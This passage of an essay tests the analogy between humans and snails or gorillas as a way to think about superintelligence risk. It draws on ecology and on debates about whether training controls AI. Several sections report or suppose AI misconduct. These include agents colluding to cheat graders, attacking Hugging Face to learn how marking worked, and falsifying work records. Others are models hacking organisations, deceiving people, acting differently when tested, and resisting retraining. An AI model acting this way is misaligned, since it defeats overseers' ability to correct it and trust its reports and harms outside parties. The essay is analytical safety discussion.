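In the last hundred years, people have wiped out dozens of snail species by mistake and have spent millions of dollars trying to get rid of others that keep coming back. Humans therefore have less control over what happens to snails than the snail-and-human analogy assumes.

### The wolfsnail in French Polynesia

The giant African land snail comes from East Africa, grows up to eight inches long and eats hundreds of kinds of plant. It established itself in Hawaii in 1936 and then spread to other Pacific islands, where farmers came to see it as a serious pest. According to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, officials and sugar planters in Hawaii began looking for its natural enemies in 1947. They eventually released 17 species of predatory snail against this pest and others. One that became established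 was the rosy wolfsnail, a fast-breeding hunter that follows other snails' slime trails, even several metres up a tree.

French Polynesia later tried the same remedy for the same pest. Officials released the wolfsnail on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977, and nobody monitored either release. Biologists have since found that the name "rosy wolfsnail" covers several similar species, and that at least two of them were introduced to the islands.

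The Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, had 51 species of *Partula*. These small tree snails feed mainly on decaying leaves and on the film of fungi and algae that grows on living ones. They reproduce slowly for snails, bearing between 4 and 41 live young a year depending on the species. In *Extinction and survival of French Polynesian tree snails (Partulidae)*, the zoologist Gerlach (2026) calculates that one wolfsnail eats about 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails in a year, more than almost any *Partula* could replace.

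The first survey on Moorea, in 1980, found that the wolfsnail had moved beyond its release point, and by 1982 it had spread widely. In 1986 surveyors could find tree snails only in one southern valley that the wolfsnail had not yet reached, and six months later those were gone too. On the island of Huahine, tree snails were abundant in 1991 and had almost disappeared by 1994. Gerlach estimates that the wolfsnails on one hectare of Raiatea could eat at least 45,450 *Partula* tree snails a year. The highest density of *Partula* there before the wolfsnails arrived was about 36,700 per hectare.

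At least 39 of the 51 species died out in the wild. Ten of these survived in captivity, and at least 29 are extinct. Older accounts often count 61 species, partly because taxonomists then recognised more kinds of *Partula*. *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* explains that the older figure also includes four species of a related genus.

The ten owe their survival partly to luck. Geneticists had kept some *Partula* species in laboratories since the 1960s, and conservationists collected more between 1991 and 1995 as the wolfsnail moved from island to island. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts to put them back. In 1995 a team released three species inside a barrier on Moorea. The snails bred, but wolfsnails kept getting in. Twenty years later, while building another enclosure on Tahiti, the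 conservationists came across wild survivors in Tahitian chestnut trees, whose bare, dry trunks seemed to put the wolfsnails off. Since then they have simply tied pots of zoo-bred snails to tree trunks.

Conservationists dab paint on each snail before its release, so any unpainted snail they find later must have been born in the wild. Most of the released populations vanished within a few months. But in September 2024 the team found four unpainted adults and 13 unpainted young of *Partula tohiveana* on Moorea. The species had once been down to four captive snails. *Once thought lost, a rare snail returns* (Royal Zoological Society of Scotland, 2025) reports that it has moved from "Extinct in the Wild" to "Critically Endangered" on the Red List, the main international register of threatened species. The Wildlife Society reports that the largest release so far put more than 7,000 *Partula*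 snails on four islands. A colony of 17 could still fail, and Gerlach and colleagues call it only a first step.

The officials who released the wolfsnail had nothing against tree snails and were trying to protect crops, so the case strongly supports the indifference claim. It goes slightly further than the example of the gardener's patio, because the officials didn't know the harm they would do, while the gardener knows she is paving over the bed.

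People who took an interest in *Partula* did it much less harm. Islanders made necklaces from about 250 shells each and crowns from about 500. The biologist Henry Crampton collected some 400,000 of the snails in the early twentieth century, yet researchers who compared his records with the snails on Moorea in 1962 found no notable decline. Dealers on Huahine collected tens of thousands for the necklace trade in the 1930s, which may have thinned the snails out, but they remained abundant there until the wolfsnail came.

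The case gives much less support to the claim about power. The release failed, because the giant African snail is still on the islands. Conservationists then spent decades trying to undo the damage and have re-established one species. So a more capable party can destroy a less capable one without being in control of events. A superintelligence might foresee side effects that agricultural officials missed in 1974, but if it didn't, its mistakes could harm humans as badly as theirs harmed the *Partula*.

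### Extinctions that nobody recorded

People know what became of *Partula* because biologists happened to be studying it. Most small animals have no such record. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* notes that in April 2023 the Red List covered about 150,000 species and counted 1,245 of them as extinct, less than 1%.

Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine argued in 2022 that the true share is much higher, because the Red List covers nearly all birds and mammals but very few invertebrates. They used land snails to estimate it. Unlike a beetle, which usually leaves nothing, a dead snail leaves a shell that a specialist can still identify many years later. If searchers keep finding old shells of a species but no live animals, it has probably died out.

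Their estimate builds on earlier work that took a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world. The researchers asked specialists which of these still existed, and separately ran a statistical model on the dates when collectors had last found each one. Cowie and his co-authors concluded that between 7.5% and 13% of all known species may have gone extinct since about 1500. With roughly two million known species, that gives

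0.075 × 2,000,000 = 150,000

0.13 × 2,000,000 = 260,000

The Red List's figure of 1,245 is far smaller. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* repeats this range but warns that the upper limit may be too high.

The weak step is extrapolating from snails to other species. Land snails move slowly, and many species live on a single island or even in a single valley, so one new predator or one cleared hillside can wipe out a species. A moth species found across half a continent is much safer. But even if other species had gone extinct at only a quarter of the rate of snails, tens of thousands would be gone.

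People intended few of these extinctions. They cleared land for farms and carried rats and ants on ships, and in most cases they probably never learned which species had died out as a result.

### Giant snails in Florida and apple snails in Asia

The Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services (FDACS) has been trying to eradicate the giant African land snail since 1969. FDACS's *Pasco County Giant African Land Snail Eradication Program Media Kit* traces the first outbreak to three snails that somebody smuggled into Miami in 1966. Officials had found more than 17,000 snails by the time they finished in 1975, after a seven-year campaign that cost $1 million.

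The snail turned up in Miami again in 2011, and eradicating it this time took ten years and cost $23 million, or $24 million by some press counts. Officials poisoned the snails with metaldehyde, a common ingredient of slug pellets, and trained two Labradors to sniff them out. The journalist Craig Pittman gives the final count as 168,538 snails, which works out at about $136 each. Members of the public reported up to 97% of the live finds, though the dogs got most of the publicity. A snail can lay up to 2,500 eggs a year by the department's figures, so missing a few mattered a lot. Officials had to wait three years after the last live find before they could declare the snail eradicated, according to CBS News' *Destructive Giant African Land Snails Officially Eradicated From Florida*.

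Officials declared their second success, against the Miami snails, in 2021. In June 2022 a homeowner near New Port Richey, on Florida's other coast, reported a giant African land snail, and within two weeks inspectors had collected 874 live ones. These had creamy white flesh, while the Miami snails had greyish-brown flesh, which suggests that somebody had brought in a new population. The City of New Port Richey says that officials confirmed the snails there again in July 2024 and had to restart the three-year quarantine, so they can't declare a third success before July 2027.

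FDACS describes its first two campaigns as the only eradications of this snail anywhere. Queensland also reported clearing a small outbreak in the 1970s, so the claim may be too strong, but successes are rare. Florida has shown that people can remove the snail from a city if they spend enough money, but not that they can keep it out, because other people want to own giant snails.

Asian rice farmers have done worse against the golden apple snail. Traders brought this South American freshwater snail to Taiwan around 1980 to farm it for food, and growers in the Philippines, Japan and other countries soon copied them. Customers didn't much like the taste, so growers threw their snails away or let them escape into irrigation canals, and the snails began eating young rice plants. The economist Rosamond Naylor estimated in 1996 that the invasion had cost Philippine rice farming between $425 million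 and $1.2 billion by 1990.

Farmers limit the damage by crushing the bright pink egg clusters, picking snails out of the water by hand, sending ducks into the fields, and planting older seedlings that are too tough for the snails to eat. But the snails can bury themselves in mud and wait out a dry season, and water carries them from one farm to the next. No major rice-growing country they have overrun has got rid of them. Some Japanese farmers keep the water shallow until the rice has toughened, then let the snails eat the weeds.

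### Emus and a clever man's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used cases like these against the argument for AI risk in his 2016 talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking is vastly more intelligent than the cat and could spend his career studying feline motivation, but he can't talk the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski points out that an AI would have no body at first, so it too would have to get its way by talking to people. He then replaces Hawking with Albert Einstein, who could grab the cat, but this wouldn't depend on his intelligence, and the cat might resist him effectively.

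His third example is about whole groups. In the 1930s, he says, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against its emus, and the emus scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

The emu campaign that Cegłowski describes, partly as a joke, was real. In November 1932 the army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds, to a wheat district in Western Australia where about 20,000 emus were eating the crop. The birds broke up into small groups when the shooting started. The soldiers tried putting a gun on a lorry, but the lorry couldn't keep up and the ride was too rough to aim. By December Meredith claimed to have killed 986 birds, about 5% of the emus, with 9,860 rounds. That is exactly ten rounds a bird, which is suspiciously neat.

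The government later paid bounties instead, and in six months of 1934 hunters claimed 57,034 of them. So farmers with ordinary rifles killed nearly sixty times as many emus as the army had. The army operation that the emus had survived was small and badly planned. Emus are still numerous today, mostly because Australia is enormous and farmers put up fences and stopped worrying about the emus on the other side.

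MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers the cat examples by saying that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone. It adds that humans are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone.

This is a good reply. Hawking could have asked a nurse to put the cat in the carrier, and people of ordinary intelligence regularly take their cats to the vet. The reply also shows one way in which humans would be worse off than the animals in the analogy, because a superintelligence could pay people to help it, which a gardener cannot do with snails. Cegłowski's examples show that intelligence needs some means of acting, but people are already giving AI systems bank accounts, computers and staff to instruct.

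### Whether pests are just not worth removing

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that "repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI thinks people could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if they weren't worried about its other effects. It also mentions a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, so that each generation has fewer females until the population collapses. On this view, pests survive because humans haven't thought removing them worthwhile.

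The emu campaign fits this well, since it was a small effort, with two machine guns used for a few weeks, and the next attempt went better. Florida fits up to a point, since the state paid for two eradications and both succeeded. Rats are another good example. A charity cleared them from South Georgia, a large island near Antarctica, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters, and declared the island free of them in 2018.

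American ranchers did think the New World screwworm worth removing. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle and other warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. The United States eradicated it in 1966, mainly by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. Apart from a small outbreak in 2017, the eradication lasted for decades, but people had to keep working to maintain it. CBS News' *Flesh-eating New World screwworm sparks emergency action in Florida* reports that the fly advanced steadily north through Central America and Mexico and infested a calf in Texas in 2026.

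The reply that humans could remove a pest but don't think it worth the cost fits apple snails worst. Farmers lost hundreds of millions of dollars to the snails and would have paid a good deal to be rid of them. They could poison every paddy and canal, but that would also kill the fish and might poison the people who eat the rice. If "not worth the cost" covers this case, it covers almost any failure. When the only way to remove an enemy is to wreck what it threatens, that is a limit on power and not just a decision about spending. The reply is useful only when somebody can say beforehand how the removal would work and what it would cost, as people could for rats on South Georgia.

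MIRI is right that these costs tend to fall as people learn more. Nobody in 1900 could have eradicated the screwworm at any price, because nobody knew how to sterilise flies in bulk. A machine that was much better at biology than people might find new, cheap methods. Researchers have used genes of the kind MIRI describes to wipe out mosquitoes in laboratory cages, but nobody has yet used one to eliminate a species in the wild.

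Greater human capability has also made the problem worse. The ships, aeroplanes and trade that made humans powerful also carried pests around the world, including giant African snails across the Pacific. The people who smuggle snails have different aims from the people who have to pay to poison them, and humans as a whole never decided whether Florida should have giant snails.

### Mountain gorillas

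Few animals depend as clearly on human goodwill as mountain gorillas. They live only in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest. In the 1980s fewer than 620 were left, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026). TRT World's *Endangered mountain gorilla population recovers to over 1,000* gives a total of 786 for 2010 and a later total of 1,004, with 604 in the Virungas and 400 in Bwindi. A later count in Bwindi found 459, which brought the total to 1,063.

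The count of 1,063 mountain gorillas comes from censuses in 2015 and 2018, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). A Ugandan official told Xinhua that preliminary results from a new census show further growth. In October 2026 allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presented the same count as a new rise from about 300 in 1990, but the 300 probably covers only one of the two populations.

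Mountain gorillas did nothing to bring about their recovery. People living near the forests get a share of what tourists pay to see them, which gives them a reason to leave the gorillas alone. Rangers and vets also protect them. Eastern lowland gorillas, which are close relatives and no less intelligent, have had much less of this protection. Deutschlandfunk reports that poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict have cut their numbers by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. They still outnumber mountain gorillas several times over.

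This supports Bostrom's remark about gorillas, but it doesn't mean that any particular human decides their fate. The Congolese government can make a forest a national park but can't keep militias out, and nobody can guarantee that a tourist won't give the gorillas a fatal cold.

### Numbers, breeding, usefulness and goodwill

| What happened | Animal | How fast it breeds | Use to people | What seems to have decided it |
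|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct by accident | Most *Partula* species | 4 to 41 young a year | Necklaces, research | Slow breeding and no defence against a new predator |
| Farmed | Chicken | Up to about 300 eggs a year | Meat and eggs | Usefulness |
| Protected | Mountain gorilla | One birth every several years | Tourism | Goodwill, backed by money |
| Protected | *Partula tohiveana* | About 16 young a year | Very little | Goodwill, and four snails in captivity |
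| Thriving despite efforts against it | Giant African land snail | Up to 2,500 eggs a year | Pets, some food | Fast breeding, and people who carry it about |
| Thriving despite efforts against it | Golden apple snail | Thousands of eggs a year | Some food, some weeding | Fast breeding in connected water |
| Thriving despite efforts against it | Emu | Usually 5 to 15 eggs in a clutch | Some meat and oil | A huge range and a weak campaign |

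Large numbers protected these animals less than one might expect. Some *Partula* species lived at densities of tens of thousands per hectare but were gone within about two years after the wolfsnail reached them. Passenger pigeons numbered in the billions in nineteenth-century North America, but the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

Breeding rate mattered more. Suppose a population multiplies by *g* each year when nobody interferes. It shrinks only if people kill more than

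1 − 1/*g*

of it every year. If giant snails increase tenfold in a good year, people have to kill over 90% of them annually just to make progress. A gorilla population that grows by 3% a year shrinks once people kill more than about 2.9%. Poachers can manage that without really trying.

The *Partula* species that survived show the same pattern, with exceptions. In captivity, three that have survived alongside the wolfsnail produce about 23 to 46 young a year, while those that died out in the wild produce 10 to 25. But *Partula otaheitana*, which produces only 9, survives on Tahiti's mountain peaks, where few wolfsnails go.

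Being useful to humans does not reliably protect an animal. Usefulness ensures that chickens continue to exist, but in conditions no chicken would choose. People made necklaces from *Partula* shells, but nobody thought of breeding the snails for the trade, and shops went on selling the necklaces for several years after the snails had disappeared from the wild. French and Italian farmers raise common garden snails for restaurants, while gardeners elsewhere kill them with pellets.

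Human goodwill most helped the animals least able to help themselves, but it usually came late and covered very few species. Zoos and geneticists saved ten *Partula* species that would otherwise have gone extinct, while at least 29 others died out.

Intelligence hardly seems to have helped animals resist human control. Gorillas are by far the most intelligent animals in the table and among the most dependent on people, whereas two of the three that people have tried and failed to control are snails. As in the analogy, a single snail is helpless against a gardener, but some snail species have been about as hard to control as anything humans have tried to. Even so, these species have not gained any control themselves. The apple snail thrives because farmers keep flooding fields, and if they all switched to maize, it would lose most of its habitat and could do nothing to prevent it.

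By these measures, humans resemble a successful pest in number and range, with billions of them spread across every continent. But they breed almost as slowly as gorillas, and their population now grows by less than 1% a year. So a steady loss that giant snails would make up in a few weeks would shrink the human population.

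## Whether it matters that humans build and train AI

Snails played no part in making humans, and the ancestors of gorillas did not choose what humans would want. AI companies, however, choose what their systems learn from, reward some kinds of behaviour, test the results and decide which systems to sell. Critics of the comparison with animals emphasise this difference more than any other. If people can make a superintelligence care about the right things, being weaker than it might not harm them.

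Joseph Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that humans build and train AI than to his doubts about whether intelligence explains human power. But in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he adds that whether people's control over training will be enough to get the outcomes they want is "a substantially further question". People have some influence over AI, while gorillas had none over human minds, so the dispute is about how much influence people have.

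### What training can reach

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think people have a great deal of influence over the AI they build. Their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic researcher, quotes their argument in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope say parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through role models, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Engineers can read and change every number in an AI system. They can also reset its memory and rerun a test, so the system can't adapt to the experiment. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another critical reply, quotes their claim that raising children and training pets seem much harder than training a friendly AI.

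The method behind this claim is gradient descent. Engineers give the system an example and measure how far its answer is from the one they wanted. This measure is the loss, *L*. They then work out, for each weight *w* in the system, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and take a small step that way:

new *w* = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope, or how fast the loss rises as the weight rises. With a weight of 0.5, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. A computer does this for billions of weights at once and repeats it over a huge number of examples. Evolution is much less precise, because mutations change genes at random and selection acts on whole animals, through whether they survive and breed.

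Belrose and Pope are right about the precision, but the loss measures only what the system does on the training examples, not what it is aiming at. Two aims that would lead to the same behaviour on every example have the same loss, so the engineers can't tell from the loss which one they have produced.

Belrose and Pope argue in reply that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would repurpose the circuitry behind the plot to improve performance. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, though he suspects this is because brains learn by a cruder method. *Some quick thoughts* argues that a system might do well in training because it wanted to survive training and pursue something else later. Gradient descent would then improve its planning without changing its aim. The answer depends largely on whether a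 hidden aim worsens the system's performance during training, which nobody yet knows for very capable systems.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Byrnes thinks parents get credit that belongs to evolution, since children are born with drives to fit in and copy people they admire. He finds it almost as absurd to say that parents sculpt children into kind adults as to say that they sculpt them into having four-chambered hearts. *Some quick thoughts* describes a hypothetical alien child born loving to sort pebbles. Rewards might teach it English, but it could still care about pebbles.

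A language model learns from human writing, so it isn't much like the pebble-sorter. Grace argues that this training might bring its values close enough to ours. People's values differ too, so there must be some room for error. She notes that AI systems that learn to draw faces hardly ever leave out the nose, and that a system that learned her values as well as that might carry them out better than she does. But drawing a face and caring about a person are different kinds of skill, which weakens her argument. A system could know what people value without caring about them, as a confidence trickster does.

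Nate Soares also doubts that access to the weights gives as much control as Belrose and Pope suggest. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* he says there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Pope replied in a comment that this missed the point, because changing a system directly gives people better control even if they have no idea how it works inside. Farmers did breed better cows for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, but they could see how much milk they were getting. It is much harder to see what an AI system will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

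### The program that ran past the coin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the disanalogy by denying that people design modern AI in the ordinary sense. A chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the *Resources for Chapter 2* on the book's website explain that AI systems run on computers but are unlike traditional handcrafted software. A programmer writing tax software decides on every rule and can find the line of code that contains it, but the engineers behind a language model write a training procedure that sets the model's weights.

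Clark (2025), who co-founded a company that makes AI, calls the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, so the description isn't confined to pessimists. Byrnes compares AI with aeroplanes. The designers of an aeroplane that tends to veer left in thin air can probably find out why fairly quickly, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work.

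*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, uses squirrels to explain why growing a system makes its goals hard to choose. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winter long before they could have understood what it was, so evolution gave them an urge to hoard nuts, which happened to work. A pet squirrel in a heated house with a full bowl will still bury nuts in the sofa. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also amplifies whatever performs well in training, which may be only a stand-in for what the engineers wanted.

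In 2022, for example, the AI researcher Lauro Langosco and his colleagues described a program they had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a small figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they then moved the coin, the program still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right. During training, this aim produced the same moves and the same score as trying to get the coin, so nobody could have told the two aims apart by watching the program play.

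The researchers also found that putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels made the program go for it much more often. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the difference between choosing a reward and choosing a goal, but it also shows that people can correct a mismatch between the two once they think of moving the coin. This is harder with a general system, because it may have learned thousands of such coincidences and nobody has a list of them.

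In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for supporting its argument with almost no empirical research. The coin result is a small piece of the evidence they ask for, but it doesn't show how far the goals of a much more capable system would drift, or whether the consequences would be deadly or just odd.

### Loyal dogs and bullying hens

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks AI is better compared to domesticated animals, whose minds people have shaped without understanding brains. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Simon Friederich respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition between companies will favour selfish AI systems. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies, and offspring resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich accept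 that AI may meet these conditions, but farm animals meet them too, and what selection produces depends on who or what does the selecting. Breeders can select for obedience, and Human Progress attributes the meekness of most dogs to breeders who ruthlessly selected against aggression.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, the optimist Simplicia expects that if people bred dogs for both intelligence and loyalty, the dogs would still be roughly loyal when they overtook us, and would give humans a share of their "hyperdog star empire". Her opponent, Doomimir, replies that when breeders select the hen that lays the most eggs in a coop, they may get a bully that does well by keeping her neighbours from laying.

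Poultry scientists have had this problem with real hens. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir got around it by selecting whole cages of related hens by their combined results. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9%, and eggs per hen more than doubled. This fits Simplicia's answer that breeding surprises people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. But Muir could count the dead hens, and his method depended on the harm being visible before he chose the next generation.

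In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a different objection. Farmers select animals for traits, such as the taste of their milk, that don't affect whether farmers can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans stay in charge. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that for decades people have selected chess programs for ability, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control.

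Chess programs are a poor test of whether humans could lose control of a superintelligence, because skill at chess wouldn't help a program resist its owners. The example does show that ability in one area needn't bring a wish to dominate, but it doesn't cover systems that can also plan, write software and deal with people.

The three scientists also worry about AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision, and Boudry agrees that these would be dangerous. Any attempt to eliminate them that missed a few would favour the ones best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and doubts that either side would win for good. He thinks AI is still a long way from this stage, because people set the tests that decide which systems get copied. He thinks this holds even if many users want different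 things from AI, and compares them to the thousands of villagers who bred dogs without a common plan.

Dog breeders have one advantage that AI developers may lose. An aggressive dog doesn't realise that breeders are selecting for temperament, so it doesn't hide its aggression in order to be bred. Geoffrey Hinton worries that AI systems may recognise when people are testing them and act differently. ABC Color reports that he calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the company that sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. If an AI system did this reliably, developers would be selecting for good behaviour in tests, and they could go on for years without noticing that the system behaved differently outside them.

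### Fixing faults as they appear

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares AI safety to aviation safety and says people don't need to solve this in advance. He says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators order inspections for metal fatigue. Engineers also prevent some crashes in advance by testing new designs and building in spare parts. He expects that if somebody invents a flying saucer, engineers will make it safe in the same way, and he thinks it would be pointless to start before one exists. He sees no categorical difference between teaching an AI to write code and teaching it not to kill everybody, and he is more afraid of people who use obedient AI for terrible purposes.

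His method has worked very well with aeroplanes. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure until it split. They learned that repeated flights had weakened the metal, and designers of later jets used this finding. The investigators could trust the test because metal fatigues the same way whether or not anybody is watching.

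Carlsmith explains why AI might be different. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Radioactive material may be hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread. An AI system that sought power would be working against the people trying to fix it.

Scott Alexander replied to Decker in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and made a similar point with a story. In the story, Decker falls into a chasm and becomes a clerk to demons, who are strong but extremely slow. They beat him for his mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he learns to avoid both. Then he finds out that they plan to make about ten million human slaves, some of them copies of him, and to give them super-strength and access to the source of the demons' own power. He asks how roughly ten thousand demons will keep control of them. One demon says they will beat any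 copy that misbehaves, since this has always worked. A duke says they can't learn to control slaves stronger than themselves until they have some. Decker suggests that the slaves might obey only while they are weak. An old scholar hits him for the thought and considers the problem solved.

Alexander asks whether Decker's method would work on Decker. The beatings taught him what to do while the demons could still beat him, but gave them no information about what he would do once they no longer could. The coin example has the same problem, except that the demons can't run the equivalent test of moving the coin without first making the slaves stronger than themselves.

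The story gives the slave a human's longing for freedom, which Steven Pinker, Yann LeCun and others doubt that AI would have. Alexander places AI systems somewhere between people and aeroplanes, and says nobody can now be certain that they will lack any particular human motive. His argument also doesn't depend on a wish for freedom. The imaginary AI system that had to keep a harbour channel deep had no such wish, but it too had reason to cooperate only while it was weak.

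Another defence of fixing faults one at a time is that small failures will come before fatal ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote this view and reply that waiting for failures is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. That comparison is unfair to people who expect small failures first and mean to learn from them. A better question is whether they will learn enough from such failures, several of which occurred in the summer of 2026.

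### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI was testing two of its models on 898 hacking problems. It ran tens of thousands of copies, and each was supposed to work alone. In June some of these agents found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed strange traffic and shut it off, but didn't work out what had happened. In July the agents found another way, and about 1,200 of them shared a message board.

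They discovered that some of the problems were impossible and started working together to cheat. They worried that the program marking their answers would detect the cheating, so several hundred of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information about how the marking worked. As far as anyone knows, they found nothing useful. Something outside their group then shut most of them down.

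METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated, and Alexander summarises its findings. The agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but these doubts very rarely held them back. METR identified 96 agents with falsified records of their work. But the agents took few steps to hide from people, and they never discussed copying themselves to computers that OpenAI didn't monitor.

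OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly. Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* (2026) that Meta disclosed in August that one of its agents had hacked another organisation. That same week, Britain's AI Security Institute said Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without being prompted.

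The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told CNN that such models are amoral rather than evil, and that they "didn't know they're cheating". He may be right that they are amoral, but his second claim doesn't fit METR's finding that the OpenAI agents knew they were going beyond their task.

Boudry's view of deception also looks weaker than it did in May, when Quillette published a version of his essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). In the version on his own site, he argues that apparent deception is largely a product of models continuing a story, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say. But the OpenAI agents were given hacking problems, not a scenario about rogue AI, and hundreds of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The human writing they learned from may still have influenced how they did it, but the intrusion was real either way.

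The incident was also a small test of Decker's method. In June OpenAI fixed the visible fault, the unauthorised traffic, but the agents were still willing to ignore the rules and did so again within weeks. Decker could fairly answer that aviation regulators wouldn't have stopped there, and that OpenAI now has a detailed report to learn from. Engineers do sometimes fix a symptom before they find the cause, but AI agents can find a way around a fix, and a faulty aeroplane part can't.

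It is harder to judge what this implies about a superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the experts who investigated for OpenAI, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring this. She expects that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Alexander writes that the incident still lacked a longer task, more awareness that people might interfere, and greater ability. He thinks none of these is too unlikely to worry about.

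But Alexander also gives a reason to discount the evidence. The agents had probably learned to cheat partly because their training included impossible problems, which companies can remove. Some research suggests that bad habits from this kind of training don't immediately spread to other situations. He worries more about training that pushes systems towards unintended goals even when engineers carry it out competently.

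The incidents show that choosing how a system is trained doesn't guarantee that it will stay within limits it understands. At least one of the two OpenAI models had gone through the company's usual honesty training. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face as a way to get good marks, which is how instrumental goals are supposed to work, so the incidents don't show that AI systems want power for its own sake. They also don't show how a far more capable system would behave, because these agents ran on computers that people could switch off, and most of the agents stopped when people did so.

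### The tiger cub, the mother and the baby

Hinton often compares today's AI to a tiger cub, which makes a charming pet but will grow up. Its owner needs to be sure that the adult tiger won't want to kill anyone. The sensible thing to do with a real cub is to give it to a zoo. But at the Starmus festival in October 2026, according to ABC Color, Hinton said that getting rid of AI isn't an option because it offers too many benefits. He therefore wants to make AI more like a mother.

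A mother is far more capable and intelligent than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because she has an instinct to look after it. Hinton wants developers to build an equally deep concern for human welfare into AI. He said people should think of such systems as their mothers and stop thinking of them as "our ridiculous assistants".

He thinks this concern must be built into the system because any other kind of control will eventually fail. He told CNN that people won't be able to keep control of these systems just by outthinking them, but might be able to make the systems care more about humans than about themselves "because we're still in control". People would therefore have to build in this concern before they lose control.

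A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code and remove its concern for people. Hinton answers that a mother may long for sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This argument works for a mother who already loves her child. But the harbour system had the same reason to avoid retraining, and a machine that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would want to keep caring about that instead.

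The baby's influence over its mother comes from a long history of selection. Mothers who ignored their young left fewer descendants, and babies that cried effectively were more likely to live. Byrnes guesses that the part of human nature responsible for compassion would amount to a few hundred lines of code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. AI has no such history of selection, so engineers would have to train it to respond to humans in a similar way, and it is uncertain what training instils.

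Evolved care can also attach to the wrong thing. A reed warbler feeds whatever opens its beak and begs in her nest. This normally keeps her own chicks alive, but a cuckoo chick can throw out her eggs and keep being fed until it is several times her size. A machine with an instinct to look after people might similarly promote something that usually accompanies human welfare, such as cheerful messages, instead of the welfare itself.

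Even care directed at the right child has limits. In the 1770s the foundling hospital in Paris took in several thousand abandoned babies a year, many from parents too poor to keep them. A baby also has no control over where the family lives or whether there is a war. It can get its mother out of bed but relies on her judgement for nearly everything else, and people who want to keep running their own affairs may not want to be in that position. Most children at least grow up and take over their own decisions.

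### Employing someone who knows more

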